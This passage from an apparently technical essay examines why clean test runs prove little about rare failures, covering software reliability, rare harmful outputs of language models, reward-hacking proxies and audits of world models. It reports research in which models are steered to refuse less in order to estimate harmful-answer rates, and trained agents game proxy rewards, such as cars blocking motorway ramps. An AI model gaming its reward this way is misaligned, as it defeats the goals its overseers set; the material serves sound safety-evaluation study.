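A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing. A stronger prior would shorten the run needed, but the confidence would then come from the prior. A system that failed ten times as often as the requirement allows would still pass a year's test with a probability of 99.99%, so passing is almost no evidence that a system meets the requirement.

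Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and examined two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers find and fix bugs, but they show that this still requires excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the software. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, they will rarely fail together. But engineers can't confirm by experiment that joint failures are rare enough, because the joint failure rate is too low to observe. Running many copies in parallel doesn't help enough either. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, and 10,000 copies running day and night would take 114 years to accumulate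 that much time.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just put an upper limit on it, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in 46 days, but putting that many on public roads would more or less amount to releasing them before the test was finished.

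These results depend on how strict the requirement is. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 clean trials, which is often practical for software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

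### Estimating rates too low to observe

A test that records only passes and failures discards a lot of information. For instance, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it might produce next, so researchers can often see how close it came to a bad output. Several groups have used such information to estimate failure rates far below 3/n, but they all need an assumption to make up for the failures they did not observe.

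In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods against known answers. They gave random strings of tokens to three small language models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They found the true rates by running each model on more than 4 billion strings of each type, then selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many samples, ordinary sampling would nearly always produce a clean run, which would give an upper bound of about one in 22,000 whichever token was tested.

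Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and the auditor samples so that one in ten does. Triggers are now 100,000 times more common, so each counts as only 1/100,000 of an observation. The estimated rate is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, which is the correct one in a million.

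Importance sampling works only if the search finds the triggers. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero, even though the true probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. An estimate of zero is therefore another clean run, and how much it shows depends on how good the search was.

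Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any triggers. It takes the model's internal state just before the output, splits it into two parts, and combines each first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 real states yield more than 4 billion artificial ones, enough to see a one-in-a-billion event. The method assumes the two parts are statistically independent, but its construction guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

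Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton scored these methods. The scoring formula didn't allow estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens and that the recombination method tended to overestimate.

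Parulekar and Liu's own method uses *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one state in ten gets past a first threshold on the way to the rare output, one in ten of those gets past a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the output has a probability of one in a billion. At each threshold the program copies the states that got through and varies them slightly, so it never has to sample an event rarer than one in ten. Varying them realistically requires a model of which internal states are normal, and Parulekar and Liu assume a particular bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. Some of their estimates were far too low because the real tails had a different shape. On a score that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. The recombination method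 did better on scores that penalise underestimates much more heavily. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the recombination method, since its errors are mostly overestimates.

All these experiments concern single tokens, which developers could block. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied whole answers to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse such requests, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

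To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. It also assumes that the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, and will probably miss any that the unsafe version rarely gives. The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates because it left out any request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, one request had an estimated probability of zero, but the estimate for a paraphrase was 14%.

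In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories would produce something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly rewrote the end of a story, favoured versions with extreme readability scores, and then corrected for that bias. With about the same number of generated tokens as ordinary sampling, they could estimate probabilities that were orders of magnitude lower. Some of the lowest estimates changed by almost their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The method also works best when the score changes gradually, because the program uses the score to move closer to the rare output. For a failure that is either present or absent, someone would have to devise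 a score that rises as the output gets closer to failing.

An estimate of the risk of one request doesn't show what will happen when users send millions of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each query in a small test set produces the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest. It uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, it will be about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and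 −1.8 at 100,000, where the riskiest query would produce the behaviour nearly 2% of the time. An auditor who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen a clean run.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that a language model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few.

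The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test set and that the trend continues beyond the data. The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change it considerably. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but a forecast for a billion queries from a test set of 1,000 would extrapolate by a factor of a million.

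## Why does a clean run's value depend on which policies were sampled?

An audit can test many policies and still have no chance of finding a counterexample. For example, an auditor might test four of the eight policies for the cleaning robot whose proxy counts only the attic. If all four clean the attic, the proxy gives each a value of 1, so no pair can be an inversion and the audit's detection power is zero.

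Four policies drawn at random do better. The only inversion is between cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, so the sample must include both policies to detect it. The attic-only policy has a 4/8 chance of being sampled. If it is, the bedroom-and-kitchen policy has a 3/7 chance of filling one of the three remaining places. The detection power is therefore 12/56, or about 21%.

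The auditor can improve on this by sampling policies in opposite pairs. Every policy has an opposite that cleans exactly the rooms the first one skips, so the eight policies form four pairs, and the inversion is one of them. An auditor who picks two of the four pairs at random has a 50% chance of including the inversion. Each of these audits tests four policies and makes six comparisons, but their detection power ranges from zero to 50%.

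A badly chosen sample can also let a bad proxy pass every comparison. Suppose training had produced the proxy (−5, 1, 1), which penalises cleaning the attic, and the sample contained only the four policies that clean it. Their true values are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the proxy gives them −5, −4, −4 and −3, so every comparison agrees, including the tie. But a robot that maximised this proxy would never clean the attic.

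A comparison of two policies depends only on the difference between their visit counts. Visits they share cancel out, along with any error in the reward for those visits. The same cancellation lets a biased world model rank policies correctly, but here it hides the error from the auditor. Comparing policies that all clean the attic can test only how the proxy treats the bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues measure a policy set's diversity by the number of independent directions its visit counts cover, and note that the ordering of a less diverse set puts fewer constraints on the reward function.

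### A thousand trajectories of one policy

If the claim is about one policy, such as "this policy never breaks the requirement", each trajectory is a sample. If the claim is about a set of policies, each policy is a sample, and its trajectories serve only to measure that policy. A thousand trajectories of one policy can determine its success rate to within about 3 percentage points, but they include no second policy to compare it with.

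The same is true when the auditor is looking for policies that break a requirement. Suppose a thousand trajectories are enough to expose any faulty policy. If the auditor tests one policy and it passes, the sample size is still one, and the exact bound from the last section, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 95% when n is 1. The result rules out only that more than 95% of the policies in the set are faulty.

With the same thousand trajectories, the auditor could run 20 policies 50 times each. That gives 190 pairs and lowers the bound to 14%, assuming 50 trajectories are still enough to expose a faulty policy. But the success rates become less precise, each uncertain by up to 14 points either way. The best split depends on whether failures vary more between policies or between runs of the same policy, which an auditor may not know in advance.

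Like repeated trials in one room, near-copies of a policy add little evidence. Ariq and Ahmad used 45 policies for each task, taken from nine training runs. If a flaw affects either every snapshot from a run or none of them, those 45 policies count as only nine, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 28% on the flaw's frequency instead of 6%.

### Why large policy sets always contain inversions

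The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, (1, 1, 0), produces no inversions among the robot's eight deterministic policies, but it can produce one if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a value of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy therefore reverses the true ranking of these two policies.

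If the robot cleans the attic with probability q instead of half the time, both values are q, so the pair is an inversion for every q strictly between 0 and 1. It stops being one only at q = 1, because the true values are then tied at 1 each. The deterministic policies pass the audit because of that tie, and even slight randomness breaks it in the direction that creates an inversion.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens in large enough policy sets. Their theorem uses three terms:

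- A reward function is *trivial* on a set if it gives every policy in the set the same value.
- Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a set if they put its policies in the same order.
- A set *contains an open subset* if it includes some policy along with every policy close enough to it, so that the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The paper's Theorem 1 covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two non-trivial reward functions have no inversion on a policy set that contains an open subset, they are equivalent on that set. So if a proxy does not order those policies exactly as the true reward does, there is an inversion somewhere in the set.

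The proof generalises what happened with the attic and the kitchen. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose two reward functions order the policies differently but have no inversions. The disagreement must then involve a tie: some pair of policies has equal values under one reward function and different values under the other.
2. Values are linear in visit counts, so the tie depends only on the difference between the two policies' visit counts. That difference can be scaled down and moved to the open part of the set, where it gives a new pair of policies with the same property.
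3. In the open part, the visit counts can change slightly in any direction that the environment allows. One of the two policies can therefore be altered to break the tie in whichever direction makes the two reward functions disagree. If the change is small enough, the strict difference under the other reward function survives. The result is an inversion, which contradicts the assumption.

Triviality has to be excluded because a reward function that gives everything the same value has ties that no change can break.

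The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within some small distance of the best achievable value, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, since both contain open subsets. This matters because a developer might object that most stochastic policies are useless and that no sensible training process would produce them. The cleaning robot shows how bad an inversion between two policies with high proxy scores can be. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), always cleaning the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2, the maximum. Cleaning the whole house, but skipping the attic 1% of the time, scores 1.99. The true values are 2 and 2.99. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best proxy score, but the proxy ranks higher the one whose true value is 0.99 lower.

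Every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward has inversions somewhere among all stochastic policies. An auditor can know this without sampling, and a clean audit of such a proxy has missed the inversions. To learn something from a clean run, the auditor has to test a claim that could be true. The claim could be about a finite list of policies that the developer is choosing between, or about how common inversions are among the policies that training tends to produce.

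### Why a finite sample can pass a faulty proxy

Inversions are easier to avoid on a finite set of policies. According to Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2, for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy orders the set differently from the true reward but has no inversions on it.

The proof changes the reward function gradually from the true reward R to its opposite, −R. This reverses the order of the policies, so a strict ranking between two policies must flip along the way. Because their values change continuously, the two policies must tie before their ranking flips. At the first such tie, the reward function orders the policies differently from R, because it ties two that R separates, but it hasn't yet reversed the ranking of any pair.

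The cleaning robot's proxy (1, 1, 0) is such a stopping point. If we start from the true reward (1, 1, 1) and lower the reward for the kitchen, no inversions occur while that reward stays above 0. At 0, cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Below 0, cleaning the attic alone scores higher, so this pair of policies is an inversion.

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that the theorem needs a correction, because it fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. Suppose a robot has three policies, which are to clean the attic never, half the time or always. Their order depends only on whether the attic's reward is positive, negative or zero. Any proxy therefore gives the right order, the reverse order or a three-way tie, and none of these is what the theorem guarantees. The theorem also fails for a set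 of just two policies. The original proof assumed that R could be changed gradually into −R without passing through a trivial reward function. This is impossible when the policies lie on a line, because the first tie makes all of them equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard this as a minor oversight, and the rest of the argument stands.

A clean audit of any finite sample of policies is compatible with a proxy that fails on the full set of stochastic policies. If the sampled policies don't all lie on a line, Theorem 2 provides a proxy that passes the audit but doesn't order them as the true reward does. That proxy isn't equivalent to the true reward on the full set either, so by Theorem 1 it has an inversion there. If the sampled policies do lie on a line, passing is even easier, because a proxy only has to get the direction along that line right.

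This holds even for an auditor who tests every deterministic policy with exact values, as the proxy (1, 1, 0) shows. The result establishes that this kind of fault is possible, but doesn't make it likely in a particular proxy. Based on this result, Skalse and colleagues still expect learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a safe setting and then validating the policy itself before release.

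Which policies expose a fault also depends on the fault. In another of their examples, the proxy values all three rooms equally, but the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. The inversion is now between cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5 in truth, 2 by proxy) and cleaning the kitchen alone (3 in truth, 1 by proxy). If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, there would be no inversion. An auditor who had chosen the best pair for catching the attic-only proxy would miss this fault.

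### The same problem in world models

The proofs about rewards don't carry over directly to world models. A policy's value is linear in the reward function, but changing a transition probability affects every later step, so the value is not linear in the world model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method.

A policy's value is a function of its action probabilities. The *gradient* of that function is the direction of change in those probabilities that raises the value fastest. Each policy has two gradients, one for its value in the world model and one for its value in the real environment. The two gradients can relate in three ways.

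- **The gradients point in different directions.** Suppose the predicted value rises fastest to the north and the real value rises fastest to the east. A small step to the north-west raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the step form an inversion.
- **The gradients point in opposite directions.** A step along either gradient produces an inversion.
- **The gradients point in the same direction at every policy where neither is zero.** Any path that keeps the predicted value constant then keeps the real value constant too, and whenever one rises the other rises. The world model and the environment put all policies in the same order.

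The last case is the hardest to prove because the auditor's policy set may contain only a small open region, and the proof has to extend the agreement from there to all policies. This works because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and an exact relationship between such functions that holds in one open region holds for all policies. So any world model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment has an inversion on every policy set that contains an open subset. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a special case of this result.

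An example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues shows how easily a sample can miss the inversion. It has three states and two actions, and each policy is a single number θ, the probability of taking the first action. The real value rises with θ throughout, but the predicted value falls until θ reaches about 0.3 and then rises. An auditor who samples only policies with θ above 0.3 will get a clean run however large the sample is, while any two policies with θ below 0.3 form an inversion.

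Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. Its proof relies on reversing the reward function, and a world model can't be reversed because probabilities can't be negative. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a counterexample with two states and two actions, in which the agent starts in each state half the time and one action in each state earns a reward of 1. They compare three policies: one takes the rewarded action in both states, one takes it in neither, and one takes the same action everywhere and so earns a reward in only one of the states. Under every possible world model, the first policy earns 1 at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. So no model can pass the audit while ordering the policies differently, as a counterpart to Theorem 2 would require.

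This means an audit of these three policies would pass any world model, even one that gets every transition wrong. Nobody yet knows which finite sets of policies do have a counterpart to Theorem 2, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that a simple rule exists.

A clean finite sample doesn't show that a world model is right about policies outside the sample. If the sampled policies all have different real values, a small enough error in the model leaves their order intact. If that error changes the order of any other pair of policies, the full set contains an inversion that the sample missed.

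### Is the definition too strict?

If nearly every proxy has inversions, we can't tell a good proxy from a bad one by whether it has them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A proxy is penalised for giving a low score to complicated behaviour that would do a lot of good, even though training would almost never find that behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

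Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and propose a different definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for some familiar kind of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The definition represents the familiar behaviour by a *base policy*, and requires the proxy's rewards to correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the base policy.

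This definition separates the cleaning robot's two proxies sensibly. Suppose the base policy cleans each room independently with probability 1/2, which gives it a true value of 1.5. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward, but one policy that maximises it cleans only the attic. That policy has a true value of 1, which is worse than the base policy's, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy (1, 1, 0) has a correlation of 0.82, and every policy that maximises it cleans at least two rooms, which beats the base policy. It therefore isn't hackable under this definition, despite its inversions among stochastic policies.

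*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the new definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The new definition is less strict because it counts only inversions between the base policy and a policy that maximises the proxy. A policy that maximises the proxy scores at least as high on it as the base policy does, so if its true value is lower than the base policy's, the two form an inversion unless the proxy scores them equally.

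Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy then produced a policy with a much lower true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The scales differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | After training on the proxy |
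|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot training | Uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

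In the traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps. This sped up traffic on the motorway and raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. An auditor who sampled only ordinary driving would have found that the proxy worked well, because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp and stay there.

Laidlaw and colleagues also calculate how far good results under the base policy extend to other policies. Let r be the correlation, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

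true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the new policy could be worse than the old one. An auditor can use the formula to decide which policies a clean result covers, although r itself is hard to measure when the true reward is unknown.

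The formula applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) criticise the definition on this point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. In states the base policy never reaches, the proxy can differ from the true reward by any amount without affecting the correlation, and intensive training may find those states.

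The proxy (−5, 1, 1) illustrates their criticism. If the base policy always cleans the attic and cleans each of the other two rooms three quarters of the time, the proxy is always 6 below the true reward, so the two have a correlation of 1. A robot that maximises the proxy never cleans the attic and always cleans the other two rooms, which lowers the average true reward from 2.5 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues use a strict definition because training often stops at policies that don't maximise the proxy, and it can suddenly jump to new kinds of behaviour. They want a guarantee that holds whichever policies training passes through. For an auditor, the two definitions suit different decisions. A developer about to release one trained policy can compare it with the base policy, which takes far less work than searching for inversions. But the result covers only that policy, so a developer who keeps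 training on the same proxy will need to repeat the comparison.

### How common are inversions among trained policies?

The theorems establish that inversions exist but not how often an auditor would meet one. Ariq and Ahmad provide some numbers for ordinarily trained policies. They used two simulated tasks, a running "cheetah" and a walking robot, and did nine training runs for each, combining three standard algorithms with three random seeds. Their world model, a group of five neural networks trained on 500,000 recorded steps, then predicted how each of the 45 policies would do over 500 steps.

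The rankings were good overall. Kendall's τ, the usual measure, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking, so if there were no ties, about 19 of the 990 pairs were in the wrong order for running and 99 for walking.

The inversion rates mentioned earlier for the walking task were 4.4% within training runs (four of 90 pairs) and 19.1% between runs that differed only in their seed (43 of 225 pairs). The four inversions within runs can affect at most four of the nine runs, so an auditor who tested all five snapshots from just one run would have had a clean audit for at least five of the nine possible choices of run.

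By subtraction, pairs of policies from different algorithms account for about 52 inversions in 675 pairs, or 8%. This is lower than the rate between seeds, even though different algorithms might be expected to produce more varied behaviour, possibly because they also produced policies of very different quality, which are harder to put in the wrong order. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) proves the general point. If a world model's estimates of policy value are never off by more than Δ, it can't invert two policies whose real values differ by more than 2Δ, because errors of Δ in opposite directions can't close the gap. The most revealing pairs are therefore policies that behave very differently but have similar real values. The cleaning robot's inverted policies are such a pair, since they have no room in common and their real values differ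 by only 1.

Ariq and Ahmad compared the error in each predicted difference between two policies with the errors on the two policies taken separately. A lower ratio means that more of the error cancels. In the walking task, the average ratio was 0.106 for policies from the same training run and 0.193 for policies from different seeds, so errors cancelled more between closely related policies. In the running task, by contrast, the ratios were 0.674 and 0.608, so related policies had slightly less cancellation. An auditor therefore can't assume that policies from separate training runs always make a harder test. Two tasks with one world model each are too few to show which pattern is more common.

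Ariq and Ahmad also tested whether a few real runs could confirm the world model's choice of the best policy. They drew pools of 8 to 32 candidate policies. Their method certified a choice only if confidence intervals for the differences ruled out every other candidate. With 16 or 32 real runs in total, it certified no choices in either task. With 64, it certified 13.2% of choices in the running task and none in the walking task.

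The intervals were extremely wide. With 32 candidates and a 5% error rate, the interval after eight audits extends 1.8 times as far in each direction as the largest error the method assumes possible. Ariq and Ahmad had hoped to narrow the intervals by starting both policies from the same conditions, so that the world model's errors would cancel run by run. The errors hardly cancelled, with average correlations between them of 0.007 and 0.090. The two policies soon moved differently, and after that the model's errors were different for each. Errors that cancel on average preserve the ranking, but they don't necessarily make a small audit more informative.

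Pool size also mattered. In the walking task, the world model's top-ranked policy fell further short of the real best when there were more candidates, with the normalised shortfall rising from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. A larger pool makes it more likely that the model will greatly overrate one of the candidates. In the running task, the shortfall was tiny and shrank as the pool grew.

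Finally, Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained them further inside the world model, which they held fixed. Comparing the policies before and after, they report inversion rates of 30% for running and 20% for walking. On average, the policies got worse in reality. The world model also predicted a decline, unlike in the classic pattern where predicted performance climbs while real performance falls, but it missed much of the real decline. One running policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted score rose from 371.6 to 372.9. Audits of size two and four detected none of the inversions in either task. Audits of size eight detected 66.7% in the running task, presumably two out of three, and none in the walking task.

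## Can a finite set of tests ever prove agreement?

A finite set of tests can prove agreement if the auditor knows how the system's behaviour in tested cases limits its behaviour in the others. Dijkstra's testers did not know this about the multiplier. For a reward function, the auditor can use the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts.

### Spanning sets of policies

An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| visit counts, but they can't all vary independently. The visits to a state have to match the arrivals there:

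Σ F(s,a) = P(start in s) + γ Σ T(s | s′,a′) · F(s′,a′),

where the first sum runs over the actions available in s, the second over all states and actions, and T is the probability of moving to s. There is one such equation for each state, which leaves |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions. Skalse and colleagues prove the same limit by a different route.

Just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane, |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies determine the whole space of visit counts, provided they are in general position, meaning that no policy's visit counts are a weighted combination of the others' with weights that add up to 1. Any other policy's visit counts are such a combination, and because value is linear in visit counts, the same weights give its value. If the proxy and the reference give each test policy the same value, they give every policy the same value, including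 stochastic ones.

In the two-state world from the first section, each action picks the next state. There are two states and two actions, so the world needs 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 test policies. The rewards are 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in 1.

| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
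| Always pick state 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always pick state 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The last row of visit counts is twice the first, plus twice the third, minus three times the second, so the fourth policy's value must be 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 5. An auditor who has tested the first three policies doesn't need to run the fourth.

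The three values don't determine the rewards. Rewards of −1, 0, 5 and 2, in the order of the columns, give all four policies the same values as before. The test proves that two reward functions agree about every policy in this environment, but they could still disagree in one with different transitions.

An auditor who cares only about rankings can accept a looser match. If there are constants a > 0 and b such that each test policy's reference value equals a times its proxy value plus b, the same relation holds for every policy and the two rankings are identical. If no such constants exist, and neither reward function is trivial, the theorem on large policy sets guarantees an inversion among the stochastic policies.

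In the cleaning robot's house, three policies are enough: cleaning only the attic, only the bedroom and only the kitchen. Each policy's value is the reward for its room. The reference gives 1, 1 and 1, while the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives 1, 1 and 0. The third test therefore exposes a fault that all 28 comparisons between deterministic policies missed, because they used only the order of the values, not their sizes.

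Three tests suffice only because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each room. Without that assumption, the robot has one decision with eight options, and the general formula requires 1 × 7 + 1 = 8 policies. For instance, if the owner also valued having the whole house clean at once, no test of a single room would detect it.

### What breaks the spanning test

The proof needs exact values, but auditors usually have estimates, and the weights can magnify the errors in them. In the two-state world, if each of the three measured values has an independent standard error of 0.1, the predicted value of the switching policy has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 3²) × 0.1, or about 0.41. Test policies that closely resemble one another produce larger weights, which increase the error further.

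The number of test policies needed can also be too large to be practical. A grid with 100 squares and four actions needs only 301, but a robot whose state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and with four actions it would need more than 3 billion.

The auditor also needs numerical scores from the reference to use the spanning test. People can often say which of two trajectories they prefer, but they can seldom give either one a consistent score.

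The argument fails for world models, even with exact values. The model's value for a policy is linear in the visit counts the model predicts, while the real value is linear in the real visit counts. The weights that express one policy's visit counts in terms of others' can differ between the model and the real environment, so agreement on the tested policies doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

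Suppose a robot stands at an open door and can push through it for a reward of 1, take another exit for 0.7, or wait. In reality the door locks after one step, so a robot that waits gets nothing. The world model wrongly predicts that the door stays open and the robot can choose again, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. In both the model and reality, always pushing is worth 1, always taking the other exit is worth 0.7, and always waiting is worth 0. These three policies would be a complete test of a reward function, but they don't fully test a world model. A robot that flips a coin at each step between pushing and waiting earns 0.5 on average in reality, while the model predicts 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.91. The model therefore ranks the coin-flipping policy above the other exit when it is really worse, an inversion that the three tests miss.

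### A driving test for robots

An auditor who can't score the reference may still be able to use preferences. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a short set of questions, like a driving test, that would establish whether any robot shares a person's values. They call a robot's policy aligned if, from every state, no other policy would earn more under the human's reward function. A looser version allows a shortfall of up to ε. Both definitions concern only the policy the robot follows, so the robot doesn't have to rank worse policies correctly.

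Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of observed actions can establish that a black-box policy is exactly aligned. For example, a robot that chooses at random between a good and a bad action has a 1/2^n chance of choosing the good one n times in a row. After 20 observations the chance is about one in a million, but it never reaches zero.

They get around this by assuming that the robot is *rational*, meaning it always takes an action that maximises its own reward function. They also assume that this reward function is a weighted sum of features that the human knows and uses too. An answer about one situation then limits what the weights can be, and the weights determine what the robot does in every other situation.

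In the cleaning robot example, the human's best policy is to clean all three rooms. Let the robot's rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen be w₁, w₂ and w₃. The robot is certain to clean the whole house only if that earns strictly more than each of the seven alternatives. Cleaning the whole house earns more than cleaning only the bedroom, for example, when w₁ + w₃ > 0. Each such inequality holds on one side of a plane in the space of possible rewards, and that side is called a *half-space*. The rewards that pass the test form the intersection of all seven half-spaces.

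Four of the seven inequalities follow from the other three, w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 and w₃ > 0, so the auditor needs to ask only three questions. Each is about whether the robot would rather clean the whole house or skip a different room. A rational robot that chooses the whole house each time is aligned.

The proxy (1, 1, 0) fails because a robot that maximises it is indifferent to the kitchen and may skip it. This is why the inequalities have to be strict. If the test allowed ties, it would pass a robot that gave everything a reward of zero, which might do anything. A robot with rewards (5, 0.1, 2) passes and will still clean the whole house, despite the inversion of ranking cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

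When the robot makes many decisions in sequence, each inequality compares a best action a in some state s with a worse action b:

w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0.

Here w′ is the robot's list of weights, and Φ(s,a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best policy. The auditor only needs to check single departures from that policy, because a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal. A computer works out all the inequalities in advance and removes the redundant ones, so the auditor can use the same short test on any robot. Brown and colleagues needed only two questions for a small grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water. One checked whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep visiting ordinary squares, and the other checked whether it preferred ordinary squares to water.

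This reverses the usual asymmetry between the outcomes of an audit, since passing proves that the robot is aligned but failing doesn't always prove that it isn't. Suppose the human likes two actions equally, and the robot takes one of them but ranks the other below a bad action. The robot fails the test even though it never does anything wrong.

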